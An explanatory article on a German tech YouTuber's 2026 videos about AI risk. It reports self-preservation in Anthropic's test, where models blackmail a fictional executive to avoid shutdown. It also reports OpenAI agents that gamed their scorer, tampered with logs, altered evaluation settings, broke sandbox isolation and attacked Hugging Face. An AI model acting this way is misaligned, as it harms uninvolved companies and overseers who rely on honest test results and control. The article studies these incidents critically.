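# Cedric Mössner on AI dangers, alignment and extinction risk

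## Who is Cedric Mössner, and what has he published about AI risk?

Cedric Mössner is a German computer scientist who has explained computing online since 2012, in German and mostly under the name The Morpheus. He makes videos, programming courses and a podcast. In the autumn of 2026 he published several videos about artificial intelligence. Their subjects include a break-in by AI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, biased advice from Google's AI about people of different nationalities, and research results that people use without understanding them. Another video from the same weeks, probably his, is about the public fear of AI.

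### Training and channels

Mössner studied computer science in Karlsruhe, Germany, and concentrated on cryptography, IT security and machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These details come from *Cedric Mössner*, an undated author biography on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO, which also mentions that he teaches on YouTube and the course marketplace Udemy. According to the biography, he values cryptocurrencies for the anonymity that people are losing to surveillance, and he wants platforms such as WikiLeaks to remain accessible to everyone. The biography mentions AI only by listing machine learning among his subjects.

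His courses also lean towards security. Comidoc's course catalogue entry, *Cedric Mössner*, lists 37 active courses, with content dating from June 2017 to February 2023. Most teach a programming language or a tool, such as Python, Kotlin, Rust or Docker. The security courses include 17 hours on theoretical cryptography, 15.5 on networks and how to secure them, and 12.5 on hacking websites, along with shorter courses on passwords and on taking malicious software apart. A few courses deal with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. In one of them, students build six networks in Python. It was last updated in January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. These courses are evidence of his technical competence but don't show whether he thought neural networks were dangerous.

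He also hosts a podcast, The Morpheus Tutorials' *Speak 1337*, which he describes as occasional talks about computer science, data protection and security, often with expert guests. In a 52-minute episode dated 22 March 2024, he and one such guest, Nico Werner, discussed why companies talk so much about cybersecurity and do so little about it. They advised taking small steps and not getting stuck in analysis. None of the episode's twenty chapter headings mentions AI, but one episode is weak evidence about the rest of the podcast.

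The podcast page links to two YouTube channels. On Mastodon, a social network without a central owner, The Morpheus says he explains complicated IT simply and lists his current subjects as tech, cybersecurity and AI. He also runs his own site on PeerTube, free software for hosting a video platform. In his YouTube video *Youtube zwingt mich dazu* ("YouTube is forcing me to do it"), he asks why social networks feel so broken and whether there is a real alternative to Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

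AI had clearly become a main subject for Mössner by the autumn of 2026, when five of his videos on AI, and a probable sixth, appeared on one German blog between 2 September and 2 December. It is hard to say when this change happened, because the blogger picks what he likes from many channels and these posts cover only a few months. Mössner had been online for ten years when ChatGPT appeared, and he may well have made earlier videos about ChatGPT, alignment or AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

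### The basic terms

A *language model* is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They usually train it further to answer requests. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as rules, so even its developers have to test it to find out what it will do in a given situation.

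An *agent* is a language model that can use tools and take several steps towards a task without a person approving each one. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, an agent can do harm directly.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. For example, an agent told to make a piece of software pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the software. *Misuse* is a separate problem, in which the system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. A misaligned agent is malfunctioning, but its operators have not lost control of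 it if they can still switch it off.

A *local model* is a language model with downloadable weights that runs on the user's own computer. In *Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* (2026), Mössner presents Qwen 3.8 27B, a local model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. The Opus of the title is a model from the American company Anthropic, which runs it on servers and can therefore monitor its use, filter requests or withdraw it. No company can do this with a copy on someone's home computer. Private individuals can also experiment on such a copy without asking anyone.

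### The videos

Christian Spaan, founder and main author of the open-source blog s3nnet, reposts videos with their descriptions and the creator's name. The dates below are when Spaan posted each video. Mössner must have uploaded each one that day or earlier, perhaps much earlier.

- *Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* ("Opus 4.6 for the home graphics card!"), 2 September 2026. Mössner asks whether the local model Qwen 3.8 really changes how people can use AI, "or not quite yet".
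- *Wie 1200 Agents HuggingFace hacken* (2026) ("How 1,200 agents hack Hugging Face"), 7 September 2026. The subject is the attack by OpenAI's agents, which Mössner found extremely fascinating from a technical point of view.
- *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?* (2026) ("What is there to the AI panic?"), 1 November 2026, probably by Mössner. An aunt's fear of AI leads to the question of how dangerous the models really are.
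- *OpenAI stellt die Informatik-Forschung auf den Kopf?!* (2026) ("Is OpenAI turning computer science research upside down?!"), 9 November 2026. The starting point is OpenAI's announcement that its AI has disproved a basic assumption of computer science, the exponential time hypothesis. It holds that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Mössner asks what falls with it and who does the work.
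- *Was hat es mit dem KI-Bias wirklich auf sich?* (2026) ("What is AI bias really about?"), 21 November 2026. Users told Google's AI that they were alone with a person of some nationality. Depending on the nationality, it recommended tea and small talk or a call to the police.
- *Die Monopolisierung der Forschung* (2026) ("The monopolisation of research"), 2 December 2026. Mössner ran a proof from OpenAI on his own computer and wonders whether people are turning into pets that use results they no longer understand.

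An earliest date can also be estimated for two of the videos. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, and the figure in Mössner's title matches the count of about 1,200 agents that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave in August 2026 in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...". If he took the number from there, he made the video in August or the first week of September. His description of the bias video looks back on a trend that went viral "in August", so that video dates from between the end of the summer and 21 November.

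Three more titles on s3nnet would fit the series: *So gut wie Opus 5 (low) für meine eigene Grafikkarte?* ("As good as Opus 5 (low) for my own graphics card?"), *Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe* ("What I have learned about local AI") and, from 12 June 2026, *Wirklich zu gefährlich für die Menschheit?* ("Really too dangerous for humanity?"). The blog's listings give no creator for any of them. The last would matter a good deal to an account of his views on AI risk, but its title is not enough to attribute it to him.

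Each of the six videos has a description of only one to three sentences. Four also have a list of chapters with starting times, and none has a transcript on Spaan's blog. The descriptions are good evidence for what Mössner reports about himself (that the Hugging Face attack fascinated him, that he studied computer science and that he ran the proof at home) and for the questions he starts from, but weaker evidence for his answers. In the description of the bias video, he asks whether the AI is simply as prejudiced as the internet from which it learned. The last chapter, which begins after almost 36 minutes, is titled "Where the bias arises", so he evidently offers an explanation there. The title doesn't show whether that explanation is the text from the internet, the later training, the wording of the request or some mixture of these. The remark about pets is also a question, and his answer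 in the video may be no.

### Who made "Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?"

The "panic" video deals more directly with the danger of AI as a whole than any other video on the list, so its authorship needs to be settled first. Spaan lists Linux Guides, a different German-language channel, as the creator. But the video plays from Mössner's own PeerTube site, and all five chapter links lead there.

Spaan's other posts suggest that the credit is a mistake. In August, he reposted *Ich habe WhatsApps Code untersucht* (2026) ("I examined WhatsApp's code"), credited The Morpheus and embedded the video from the same PeerTube site. He did the same with the videos on Qwen and Hugging Face. In October, he credited s3nnet's *KI findet Kernel-Lücken* ("AI finds kernel vulnerabilities") to Linux Guides and used YouTube instead. Spaan published at least six posts on 1 November alone, which may explain the mistake.

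The wording also supports this, though less strongly. The October description from Linux Guides uses an impersonal "we" to introduce an analysis of how an AI system found a security hole in the core of the Linux operating system. The "panic" video begins with somebody's aunt, and its first chapter is called "My graphics card blackmails Kyle". Mössner writes his descriptions in that personal style, and he had shown a model for home graphics cards two months earlier. Many other video makers talk like this and own graphics cards, so the resemblance would prove little by itself.

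PeerTube sites can show each other's videos, so a video on Mössner's site may not be his. Spaan's posts of the bias video and the research video, for example, use his blog's PeerTube site rather than Mössner's, but both videos are credited to The Morpheus. A Linux Guides video could have appeared on Mössner's site in the same way, or Mössner could have hosted a guest. Both seem less likely than a wrong name in the blog post. Mössner therefore probably made the video, and the views in it are probably his, but this is unconfirmed. The channel name under the video on the PeerTube site would show whose it is.

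## How does he explain deception, loss of control and misuse?

Mössner explains these dangers through particular cases, which he tries out on his own computer when he can. He ran OpenAI's proof at home and probably did the same with a well-known blackmail test, but only people with access to OpenAI's records could reconstruct the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The blackmail of Kyle

The "panic" video opens with the chapter "My graphics card blackmails Kyle", which lasts almost ten minutes according to the chapter list that Spaan posted. Kyle is almost certainly Kyle Johnson, a character whom an AI system blackmails in a widely known test that Anthropic's researchers published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*.

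In Anthropic's test, a language model works as an email agent at a fictional company. Its instructions give it a goal, such as advancing American interests. The company's emails show that its direction now conflicts with that goal and that Kyle, an executive, plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Other emails show that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use this information. It can object, write to Kyle and threaten to expose him, or do nothing.

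The researchers ran this test on 16 models from several companies. In the main version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted it for that model, and the rate was then 9%. In other versions of the story, the threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail even when the company's goals matched the model's. Explicit instructions against such behaviour lowered the rates, but not to zero.

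The researchers had reservations about their own scenario. They had ruled out most harmless options and put the affair and the shutdown side by side in a small pile of emails, where a model could easily take the affair as a hint. They also knew of no case of a model behaving like this in real use. The rates are harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real and sometimes that it was probably a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it had called the situation real and in under 7% of those where it had called it a test. The model may behave worse when it believes the stakes are real, or the runs in which it noticed the artificial set-up may have differed in other ways.

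Mössner's chapter heading suggests that he repeated the test, or something close to it, with a local model. Taken literally, it also means at least one run ended in blackmail. He doesn't name the model in the description or say how many runs he did. Qwen 3.8 27B is a reasonable guess, because Spaan had posted Mössner's video about it two months earlier, but other models also fit on a home graphics card.

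### What a test at home can show

Anthropic released the code for its experiments, so rerunning them requires no permission and little money. With a local model, the experimenter also controls the whole set-up. The weights stay the same, whereas a company can change a hosted model overnight. The company might also add a filter that blocks the threatening email, and the test would then show what the filter does rather than how the model behaves.

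A single run shows very little about how often a model does something. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same emails can lead to blackmail in one run and a polite objection in the next. Even if a model blackmails Kyle in only 5% of runs, an experimenter who keeps trying will almost certainly get a case to show on camera. Twenty harmless runs in a row can also mislead, because a model that resorts to blackmail 10% of the time will produce such a series about one time in eight. Anyone repeating the experiment therefore needs to do many runs, and viewers need to know how many there were.

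By the autumn of 2026, Kyle's story had been on the internet for more than a year, and a newer model may well have been trained on accounts of it. Such a model might recognise the test and behave well, or it might reproduce the ending it learned in training. A careful experimenter would change the names and the secret to see whether the rate of threats changes. They could also remove the shutdown from the emails. If the model still threatened Kyle, fear of replacement (or whatever in the model corresponds to it) could not be the explanation.

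Even a careful rerun would test only one model, in this case a compressed copy. It wouldn't show the rate for Claude or GPT, or how often agents in real companies come across an affair and a shutdown notice at the same time. It would also provide little evidence about loss of control, since the owner of the graphics card can switch the model off.

A rerun can refute the idea that blackmail is peculiar to one company's product. It also makes it easier to judge the common objection that the model is only acting out a story. That may be true, and it matters for deciding whether the model has anything like a wish to survive. It matters much less to Kyle, because if an agent has access to a real email account, its threats reach the recipient even when it writes them as part of a role.

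### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company. OpenAI had set them to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, and had put each one in a separate sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents developed a cheat within four hours that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, in part by trying to tamper with logs.

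The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that language models sorted its security alerts and that the connection between several alerts exposed the break-in. The company then used its own agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

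Mössner's title, "How 1,200 agents hack Hugging Face", therefore overstates the number of attackers. There were 1,200 agents on the message board, but some 500 of them did not join the attack, and at least one refused outright because it judged the plan to be malicious. Mössner may well explain this in the video, but the difference is important for understanding the danger. If all 1,200 had attacked, the natural conclusion would be that any such agent does so when it gets the chance. Since many did not, it is more useful to ask why agents in similar situations behaved so differently.

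METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could get a better score. It found no sign that stealing the answers was their main aim. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could solve security problems, while the agents pursued the score. It was also deception, because they tried to make the scorer record successes they hadn't achieved. None of this requires hatred of people or a plan to escape. But the harmless motive isn't very reassuring, since it was enough to lead hundreds of agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task.

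In the description that Spaan reposted, Mössner talks about the technical side and asks viewers what they think, but doesn't say what he thinks the agents were trying to achieve. He teaches IT security, so his enthusiasm for the technique is unsurprising, and it doesn't mean that he considers the attack harmless.

He also calls the event "the OpenAI Hugging Face attack", which names the company without saying how much blame it deserves. There is a good case that it deserves a lot, because although the agents wrote the commands, OpenAI chose to run many of them on hacking tasks and failed to keep them apart. The company appears to have taken the incident seriously. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it slowed the development of its most advanced models while it improved its safeguards. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, as the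 Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Mössner's video came out more than two months before the lawsuit, so it couldn't take it into account.

For several days the agents did things that OpenAI had tried to prevent, so its isolation of them had clearly failed. METR's findings don't show, however, that OpenAI could no longer stop them. An event on 19 July came closer to a loss of control. According to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "AI #195" (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. When agents can change the tests people use to judge them, it is harder for people to notice that anything needs correcting.

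Like any outside commentator, Mössner could not check these facts himself and has to rely on the investigators. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the text, though the investigators say that, apart from exceptions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had to work out which of the agents' records they could believe, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, as noze notes.

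### Misuse and everyday harm

The third chapter of the "panic" video, "What has really already happened out there", runs for about seven and a half minutes and comes directly before the chapter on the end of the world "in percent". Mössner names none of its cases in the video's description. The Hugging Face attack would be an obvious choice, as he had already made a video about it.

That attack would not be an example of misuse, however, since no user had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. In his six video descriptions, Mössner never mentions a criminal, a state or anyone else who used AI against other people, though he may do so in the chapter itself. For now, his position is least clear on misuse, which is a little surprising for someone who has taught security for so long.

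The bias video covers a harm that can occur without a malicious user or an agent. Mössner writes that he wanted to properly understand what was happening when Google's AI changed its advice depending on a person's nationality. The chapters in s3nnet's listing include "Alone with a man", "One detail flips the advice", "When money is involved" and "Who is the terrorist?". They look like variations on the original request, but his description includes no results.

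Changing one detail at a time is the right way to study this kind of bias. If two requests differ only in the nationality, and over many repetitions the AI recommends tea for one and the police for the other, the nationality must have made the difference. The method is weaker for a hosted service, because Google could have changed its AI between the trend in August and the video in November. The method also doesn't reveal where the bias comes from, because an outsider sees only the answer.

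### The proof and the pets

Mössner's best-documented home experiment appears in his video on research. He writes that he ran "OpenAI's Lean proof" on his own machine, and that the computer finished before he had finished reading the abstract. Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the claim and every step of the argument, and a small core program checks that each step follows logically from the ones before it. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

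He doesn't name the proof in his description. The best candidate is OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which Spaan had covered in a video posted three weeks earlier. OpenAI may have released other proofs in Lean in the meantime, so this is a guess.

Whichever proof it was, a successful run establishes that the formal claim is true, given Lean's basic axioms. Mössner doesn't have to trust OpenAI for this or understand the argument. He still has to check whether the formal claim means what the announcement says it means. If the proof does concern the exponential time hypothesis, a reader would have to look up how the Lean file defines an algorithm and its running time, because a mistake in these definitions could turn a correct proof into a proof of something else. They would also have to check that the authors had not added an assumption of their own. Reading the definitions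 takes much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the field.

This gives Mössner some reason to ask whether people are turning into pets. The last two chapters in s3nnet's listing are "Who checks all this?" and "Trust without understanding", so he evidently spends a good part of the video on the question. The comparison is a good one because a dog benefits from central heating without knowing how it works, and can't repair it or decide to replace it.

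People have long relied on proofs they haven't studied. Hardly anyone who uses encryption has read the proofs behind it, and even mathematicians do this with some of the theorems they use. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. There were too many cases to check by hand, and some mathematicians complained that the proof explained nothing, but Appel and Haken understood their own strategy. When an AI writes a proof, it is possible that no human understands even the strategy at first.

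I think the comparison only partly fits, since people can study a Lean proof afterwards. It contains every step, so mathematicians can search it for the main idea and write a version for human readers. But if AI systems produce proofs faster than people can digest them (s3nnet lists the first chapter as "The flood of AI research"), most may stay unread. People would then become dependent on AI without having lost any ability, simply because they had no time to use it.

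The video's title, "The monopolisation of research", raises a question of power, but Mössner doesn't say in the description who holds the monopoly or how it came about. Judging by his own experiment, anyone with an ordinary computer can check the proof, so OpenAI has no monopoly on verifying it. But if finding such a proof takes a model that only OpenAI can run, the company decides which problems the model works on and which results to publish, and outsiders can check only what it releases.

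## How does he weigh extinction warnings, and how do viewers respond?

Mössner's aunt told him that AI simply frightens her. In the description of *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?*, he asks how justified this fear is and how dangerous the models really are. He doesn't answer there or say what he told her, so his verdict on extinction remains unknown, but the chapter list shows how he approaches the question.

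According to the starting times Spaan lists, Mössner reaches the chapter "Weltuntergang in Prozent" ("The end of the world in percent") after almost twenty-five and a half minutes. He first covers the blackmail test, the people who test the large models and what has already gone wrong. The percentages get less than seven minutes, the shortest time of these four subjects. The order makes sense, because someone who hears "10%" at the start has no way to judge it.

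In the last chapter, "Wo wir gerade stehen" ("Where we stand right now"), Mössner could tell his aunt that today's models are still too limited to threaten humanity, or that the incidents are getting worse. His wording fits either conclusion. "Panic" sounds a little dismissive, but he asks what there is to it. He is also fond of the word "really". In the description that Spaan reposted with the Qwen video, he wonders whether the model "really" changes how people can use AI. This may reflect scepticism, but almost anyone who makes explanatory videos would write this way.

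### Who tests the large models

After the experiment on his graphics card, Mössner spends just over eight minutes on models too big to run on one card. He doesn't name any testers in the description, but there are only a few candidates. Developers test their own models before releasing them. Some also let in outside evaluators such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Several governments have set up testing institutes, the best known of which is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

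Safety tests have themselves caused incidents. In *Kann uns die KI killen?* ("Can AI kill us?"), a fact check for the website Mimikama, Wannenmacher (2026) covers events at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and sets out which are proven. He writes that agents attacked real systems, secretly exchanged information and tried to manipulate people during safety tests. The safety of testing for dangerous abilities depends on how well the agents are isolated from the internet.

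Outside testers also depend on the company they are examining. The company decides which version of a model they see, for how long, and often what they may publish, as with METR's report on the break-in. Testers who antagonise the company may not get access next time. Mössner avoids this problem by using a local model, but he can't examine the strongest models this way, and those matter most for extinction risk.

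A test can show that some agents will attack a company to get a better score, but even an excellent test is not enough to establish a probability of extinction. That also requires estimating how capable later models will be, whether they will behave the same way, how much access people will give them, and whether anyone will notice the trouble in time. Two researchers can therefore accept every test result and still give very different figures. The blackmail rates from Anthropic's invented story can't serve as an estimate of disaster either.

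### The end of the world in percent

People who discuss AI risk use *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Mössner gives no figures in the description, either his own or other people's.

Two p(doom) figures may differ only because they refer to different events. One person might count only human extinction, while another also counts futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control. The second figure should be higher even if both people have the same expectations about the future.

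The period also matters. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year at a constant rate, because someone with a 99% chance of surviving each year has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. Readers can't convert a 10% figure to a yearly rate without knowing the period. It could refer to the next decade or to the whole future of humanity, and the difference matters a great deal to the aunt.

Finally, some estimates of extinction risk assume that companies will continue as they are, while others allow for government intervention, perhaps prompted by the warnings themselves. Someone could therefore consider extinction likely if companies continue as they are, but unlikely overall.

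Two statements from the autumn of 2026 show how easily this causes confusion. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to Übermedien's *„Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten“* (2026) ("Of course we can stop them"), a former Anthropic researcher, evidently Coxon, claimed that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. That claim specifies an event and a period but no probability. On the same page the German journalist Eva Wolfangel predicts that AI systems will eventually hack critical infrastructure or destroy something else that people depend on, if the companies carry on as they are. She specifies a condition but no period, and her event is far smaller than extinction. Although the two sound like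 opponents, their predictions could both come true or both turn out wrong.

Nobody can check a p(doom) against past results, either. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can count whether it rained on about ten of them. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the estimates. People can still have better or worse reasons for their estimates, but the percentage sign makes them look more like measurements than they are. A careful treatment would give the event, period and condition for each figure, and the reasoning behind it.

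### Whom he relies on

No use of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky or the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Mössner's videos has come to light.

Mössner has at least an indirect connection to the companies' safety researchers, because the blackmail test almost certainly comes from Anthropic. He seems to have kept the researchers' story, but it is unclear whether he also accepts their argument that agents may turn against the people they work for. He might think the test reveals a real danger, or that it mainly shows how easily people can get a model to play a villain.

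This choice of source matters to a debate in the German press at the time. Anthropic both sells AI and warns about it, so a sceptic may suspect that its frightening experiments are also good publicity. A home experiment partly answers this, since viewers don't have to take Anthropic's word that such behaviour occurs. But if Anthropic chose an especially dramatic scenario, repeating it can't correct for that.

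### Are the warnings advertising?

Spaan posted the "panic" video on 1 November, after the German-language press had spent two months arguing about extinction warnings, and often about the motives of the people giving them. In *Panikmache der KI-Firmen* ("Scaremongering by the AI companies"), published in the newspaper taz on 14 September, Schmollack (2026) wrote that the warnings were probably more a marketing strategy than a sign of real danger.

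The suspicion is understandable, because a company that warns that its product might wipe out humanity is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It may also gain from regulation if large companies can afford to comply and small competitors can't. In *Warum verbreiten Tech-CEOs die KI-Weltuntergangsszenarien?* ("Why do tech CEOs spread AI doomsday scenarios?"), written for the Swiss site watson, Knuchel (2026) pointed out that the executives combine their warnings with calls for regulation, and offered six theories about what they hope to gain.

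The German news site n-tv published two articles on the question. On 1 October, in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* ("Why are AI companies, of all people, warning of the apocalypse?"), labelled "doom trolling", Stoppel (2026) examined the critics' suspicion that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are acting out of calculation rather than real concern. Stoppel also asked how likely such a catastrophe is. On 3 October, in *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen* ("AI horror warnings are the ideal advertising for tech giants"), Lohner (2026) argued that companies are likely to benefit from warning about their own products, however large the risk really is.

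If, as Lohner says, the warnings are profitable whether or not they are true, the profit is no evidence that they are false. It is a good reason not to take a company's word for the danger, but concluding that the danger is small, as Schmollack does, requires evidence about the AI systems themselves.

The critics also disagree about the motive. Adami (2026), in *Sogenannte „künstliche Intelligenz“* ("So-called 'artificial intelligence'"), wrote in the Luxembourg weekly woxx on 22 October that the doomsday scenarios are partly an advertising campaign and partly an expression of the technology companies' ideology. These accusations differ because an advertiser may not believe the slogan, while people with an ideology usually believe it and can be sincerely wrong.

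Wolfangel, who has researched AI for more than ten years, also blames the media. In the podcast that Übermedien published on 8 October, she says that reporters keep repeating the companies' narratives. In her view, the companies use the frightening story mainly for marketing and falsely claim that their systems are too powerful for anyone to stop. She doesn't consider AI harmless, as her prediction about infrastructure shows, but she objects to the idea that the damage is inevitable and says that people could simply ban whatever leads to it.

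The obvious reply to these critics is that people with nothing to sell also warn about AI. In 2023 hundreds of researchers, many of them at universities, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several AI companies signed too, but that doesn't mean the professors were advertising AI. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and publicly accused the company, so advertising it is an unlikely motive. In *Experte schlägt Alarm* ("Expert sounds the alarm"), published in the Berliner Morgenpost on 9 October, Kugler (2026) presented Julian Stastny, a German who does AI research in the United States. Stastny warns that the technology could soon get out of control, so that nobody could switch it off any more.

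Independent researchers can be wrong, and dramatic warnings bring them attention too. People who reject the warnings can also have an interest in doing so. Übermedien mentions that the head of the French AI company Mistral considers the drastic warnings a sham debate. Mistral would hardly benefit if its customers or European governments became afraid of AI. Anyone who dismisses the warnings because of who profits from them should be just as suspicious of this reassurance.

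Wolfangel and Stastny disagree less than their headlines suggest. She says people can stop AI systems, and he says the time may come when they can't. Both could be right if people can stop these systems now but will later lose that ability. The important question is then what would cause that loss, for instance copies of a model on many computers, dependence on AI in hospitals and power stations, or competition between states. Wolfangel's proposed ban would also have to come before that point.

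Mössner's position in this dispute is unknown, though he keeps some distance from what companies say about themselves. He begins the description of his video on the exponential time hypothesis, which s3nnet reposted on 9 November, with "OpenAI writes", attributing the claim to the company. For the later video on research, he ran an OpenAI proof himself. Attributing and checking claims is a good way to deal with an interested party, but it works much less well for extinction warnings, because no program can check a forecast about the next ten years.

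### What is known about his viewers

There is very little evidence of how viewers responded. On 24 August 2026, The Morpheus had about 3,480 followers on Mastodon and had written about 1,220 posts there. This was nine days before Spaan reposted the first of the six videos, so the follower count can't reflect any response to them. Mastodon is also a small network, and he uses it only as a sideline to his videos. No press report or viewer comment on the "panic" video has been found.

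Spaan is the only viewer whose opinions on AI are available. He reposts Mössner's videos with the same line each time, wishing readers much enjoyment, and adds no other comment. A repost therefore shows that he found a video worth watching, but not whether he agreed with it.

He gives his own view in s3nnet's *About: KI ist ein Hammer* ("AI is a hammer") of 9 September 2026. He writes that AI is only a tool, like a hammer, which people can use on a nail or on a skull, and that people can still decide for themselves how to use it. He compares critics of AI to people who blame the wine instead of the innkeeper. He expects AI to stay, as the internet has, and is glad of it.

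The hammer comparison works for misuse, where the harm comes from what a person wants. It fits the Hugging Face break-in badly, because a hammer doesn't choose its target. Spaan, who had reposted Mössner's video on that attack two days earlier, could answer with his innkeeper comparison and blame OpenAI. But blaming OpenAI doesn't explain how to prevent the next attack, since the company didn't want the last one.

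This is one man's opinion, published almost eight weeks before the "panic" video appeared. He doesn't mention Mössner in it, so it doesn't show how the videos affected him.

Comments would be better evidence, but only a small minority of viewers write them, and those viewers select themselves. Mössner ended his description of the Hugging Face video by asking viewers what they thought, and the people who answer are likely to be those with strong opinions or technical knowledge. A frightened viewer who watches to the end and feels slightly better or worse will probably not comment.

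View counts include the silent viewers but don't measure what they thought. According to Fortune, Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. That count includes people who scrolled past, laughed or already agreed. To find out whether Mössner changes anyone's mind, a researcher would have to ask people how dangerous they think AI is, show half of them his video and the other half something unrelated, and then ask everyone again.
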